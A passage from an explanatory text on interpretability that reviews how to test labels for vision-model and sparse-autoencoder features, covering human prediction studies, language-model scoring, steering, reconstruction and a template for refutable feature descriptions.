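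A label can pass these checks and still be wrong. Suppose a feature detects snouts, and 95 of 100 test photographs show either a dog with a visible snout or no dog. The other five show dogs from behind. The label "dog" gives the right prediction for the first 95 and fails only on those five. A test can distinguish "dog" from "snout" only if it includes enough photographs for which the two labels predict different responses.

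### Asking people to predict

People can predict which image will activate a feature more strongly when the choice is easy. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs that activated a feature map in InceptionV1 strongly or hardly at all. People then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, and were right 92 percent of the time. They were right 82 percent of the time when the examples were synthetic images, generated by a computer to maximize or minimize the activation. With only one strongly activating example, they were right 73 percent of the time if it was a photograph and 65 percent if it was synthetic. But the new photographs came from the extremes of activation, so a person could, for example, correctly pick the one with a dog without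 knowing which part of the dog activated the feature map.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of covering part of an image. They started with a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covered in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. They then asked 323 crowdworkers to choose the copy with the higher activation.

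Crowdworkers were right 60 percent of the time without examples and 66 to 68 percent of the time with them, whether the examples were photographs, synthetic images, a mixture, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Two simple rules that use no examples were each right 63 percent of the time. One chooses the copy that leaves the main object visible, and the other chooses the copy whose square covers the less varied pixels. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers.

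The blurred photographs showed people exactly which patch mattered in each example, but these people still predicted no better than people who saw whole photographs. So someone who has looked through a feature's hotspots and feels sure of the label may still be unable to predict what covering a snout would do.

Hotspots may still be useful despite this result. The blur hid surroundings that might have helped people recognise the patch, and a 90-pixel square covers about 16 percent of a 224-pixel image, so it often hides several candidate parts. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. The units were single channels of a CNN, and an SAE feature might be easier to predict.

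### Describing patches one at a time

More recent tests use language models to make the predictions. In the version by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a captioning model describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid separately. For one SAE feature at a time, the procedure is:

1. Give a language model the captions from five strongly activating photographs, with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10.
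2. Have it write a one-sentence explanation.
3. Give it the explanation and the captions from five other strongly activating photographs and five random ones.
4. Have it predict the activation in each of the 160 cells.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. In one of these combinations, shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry useful information. Sixteen people also did the task for two features, looking at the images instead of captions. Their scores on 14 images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with so few images the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

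Chiaburu and colleagues concede that a fixed grid divides an image without regard to its content, which is a serious limitation for features that depend on context. If a feature fires on brown fur only when the fur belongs to a dog, a cell of dog fur and a cell of coat fur could have the same caption but very different activations. The published prompt lists the captions without indicating which cells are neighbours, so the language model is unlikely to infer what surrounds the fur. A low score could therefore mean that the feature depends on context, that the captions left out something important, or that the feature has no simple description.

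A high score needs checking too. The explanation that one feature responds to green vegetation scored 0.76. But one of the cells used to write that explanation showed blue and white sky and had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than a grassy field. Two cells showing a bird's feathers had an activation of 3. All the photographs were of birds, so the feature may respond to the background around a bird, which is often green. A cell of water in the test photographs had an activation of only 2, which counts against that idea. Photographs of birds against a clear sky would be a good test of both explanations.

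The score also combines how well the explanation predicts which photographs activate the feature with how well it predicts where in a photograph the feature fires. For the vegetation feature, the published excerpt of the results begins with six cells with activations of 4 or 5 and ends with five with activations of 1 or 2, probably because the strongly activating photographs came first. A language model could score well by recognising which photographs activate the feature and giving every cell in a photograph the same value. Calculating the correlation within each photograph would show whether the explanation also predicts where the feature fires.

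### Steering a blank image

Another approach starts from the feature's effect instead of its top images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used vision-language models, in which a vision encoder passes its tokens to a language model. They gave the encoder a plain white image and added one feature's decoder direction $d_j$ to every token at one layer:

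$$h'_p = h_p + \alpha\, d_j$$

Here $h_p$ is the vector at position $p$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Changing a model's activations in this way is called steering. They then asked the language model to describe the image.

The descriptions were tested by having an image generator draw pictures from them. The table gives the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance level.

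| Evidence behind the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with inactive patches hidden | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images with active patches highlighted | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top images with inactive patches hidden, plus steering | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Top images with active patches highlighted, plus steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering in random directions scored about 0.44 in Gemma 3, so the descriptions depend on the feature. Apart from this random baseline, steering alone did worst, but it improved the descriptions from top images in every case.

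Ferrando and colleagues also compared descriptions for the 300 features where steering and top images differed most in how well the described region matched the activation map. In InternVL3, descriptions from highlighted top images named an animal for 125 features whose descriptions from steering named background. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this to 19. For one feature, the top images led to a description of a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while steering led to one of intertwining branches with berries. Because the features were selected for these large differences, the counts don't show how common the mistake is.

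Highlighting produced many more animal labels in this group, but across all features its descriptions predicted activations at least as well as those produced by hiding the inactive patches. This is probably because a generated picture of a bird on a branch also contains a branch. A description can therefore pass this test even if it names the wrong part of the picture. Catching the mistake would require generating separate pictures of the bird and the branch.

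A description from steering has a different weakness. It reflects the feature's effect on the language model, which may not match what activates the feature in a photograph. For a feature that fires on the grass around a rabbit, the description might mention the rabbit, the grass or both, and only edited photographs would show which of them must be present for the feature to fire. A model may also invent content for the blank image. Without steering, the largest Gemma model described a bird in flight, while two smaller ones correctly described a white space. Recording the unsteered description first lets researchers spot such inventions.

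### Rebuilding the image with more or less of a feature

The method in *From Activation to Intervention*, which changes patch vectors and turns them back into an image, also works for a single patch feature. It multiplies the feature's activation $z_p$ by a factor $\gamma$ at the patches where the feature is most active, and changes each patch vector to match:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_p\, d$$

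Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 4 makes it four times as strong. The top images for one bird feature suggested that it responds to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that it responds to colour.

The experiment compared kinds of evidence by having a language model predict which of two new photographs activated a feature more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall, but one activated the feature less than 15 percent as strongly as the other. Each figure below is the percentage of correct predictions for 1,000 features with five pairs each, and guessing would give 50 percent.

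| Evidence | Birds, DINOv3 | Cars, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Top images, low-activation images and reconstructions | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

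Adding low-activation images helped most, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points over top images alone in all eight combinations of dataset and model. These images take almost no extra work to find, because ranking photographs by activation identifies the lowest as well as the highest. Adding reconstructions to the top and low-activation images raised accuracy by another 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven combinations and lowered it by 0.7 in the eighth.

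Reconstructions may help so little because many of them fail. When the researchers ran the vision model on the rebuilt pictures, the patch feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. If strengthening a "white tail" feature produces a picture in which that feature is weaker, the picture is poor evidence about the feature. Running the model once on each rebuilt picture and measuring the feature's activation identifies these failures.

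The sentences in the table were based only on top images. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, sentences based on all three kinds of image still gave lower accuracy than the images themselves, 67.1 percent compared with 72.9. It therefore makes sense to publish a few top and low-activation images with every label.

These results provide little evidence about features that fire away from the object, because the benchmark excluded any feature with more than 20 percent of its activation on the background. Reconstruction may also be less informative for such features. *From Activation to Intervention* includes an "Elsewhere" feature in DINOv3 that fires more strongly around the bird than on it. Changing the feature's strength altered nearly the whole picture, which doesn't show what had activated the feature.

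### When the arrangement matters

An explanation can identify the right objects but omit how they have to be arranged. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, argue that heatmaps don't show this arrangement. A person wearing a stethoscope is probably a doctor, while a person with a stethoscope pressed to their chest is probably a patient. A heatmap that highlights the person and the stethoscope could look the same in both cases. They also describe two images of the same two triangles, set at different angles to each other. If a model classifies the images differently, they expect both heatmaps to highlight just the triangles.

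Their own experiment only weakly supports this argument. They trained two models to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle in street photographs and the orientation of simple shapes, and looked at maps from five attribution methods. LIME highlighted the nearest vehicle but didn't show that distance mattered. However, neither task requires comparing two objects in the picture. A model can judge a vehicle's distance from its size and position in the frame, and orientation is a property of a single shape. The maps failed to show how the model used the highlighted region, but that is a more general problem than missing relations.

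The triangle example also needs a qualification when applied to a single feature. If the feature's activation is 10 for one arrangement of the triangles and 0 for both the other arrangement and the baseline, its integrated-gradients scores must add up to 10 in one map and 0 in the other. The two maps therefore can't be identical, but they may look identical if the software rescales each map to its own maximum. Printing the total beside each map would reveal the difference, though it would show only that the arrangement matters, not which aspect of it.

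An experiment can test the arrangement by moving an object without changing it. These are invented activations for a feature that someone has labelled "doctor":

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Person wearing a stethoscope | 10 |
| Same person, stethoscope on the desk | 3 |
| Person alone | 2 |
| Stethoscope alone | 1 |
| Empty room | 0 |

With the stethoscope around the person's neck, the interaction is $10 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 7$. With the stethoscope on the desk, it is $3 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 0$. Having both the person and the stethoscope in the picture adds nothing extra unless the person is wearing the stethoscope. The usual four conditions would have shown the interaction of 7 but not that it depends on the arrangement. The experiment on macaques used this design, placing the same object either above a body or elsewhere in the photograph.

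The argument therefore holds in a limited form. A heatmap can help find objects worth moving, but testing a claim about their relation requires images in which only that relation changes.

### A template for one feature

A useful explanation of a feature includes where it fires, what makes it fire, what context it depends on and what result would refute the explanation. The example below is the CLIP feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair".

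| Entry | What to write | "Despair" |
|---|---|---|
| Where it fires | The hotspot in several images, and whether it falls on a high-norm token | On bare floor in the published example; token norm not reported |
| What drives it | The regions that change the activation, and the method that found them | Spilled pills, according to attribution |
| What context it needs | Anything outside the hotspot that must be present, and any arrangement it must have | The pills and reportedly a frowning face; arrangement unknown |
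| What would refute the account | A result that the account rules out, with a threshold | Covering either the pills or the face leaves more than half of the activation |

The tester should set the threshold, here one half, before seeing any results. The floor patch should stay visible, and the usual control should cover a background area of the same size.

The name "Despair" makes a claim about more than one photograph, so testing it requires new photographs on which it disagrees with narrower labels:

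| New photograph | "Despair" | "Spilled pills with a frowning face" | "Spilled pills" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spilled pills and a frowning face | High | High | High |
| Spilled pills and a smiling face | Low | Low | High |
| Spilled pills and no people | Low | Low | High |
| A person slumped with their head in their hands, no pills | High | Low | Low |

Ten or twenty different photographs of each kind would be a reasonable start, with random photographs to show what counts as a low activation. The photographs of a slumped person best test the published name, "Despair". If they activate the feature strongly, they support that name, and the claim that the feature fires only when pills and a frowning face appear together is wrong. If only the photographs in the top row activate it, "spilled pills with a frowning face" is the better label. If all the photographs with pills activate it, the face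 was probably irrelevant, and the label should be "spilled pills".
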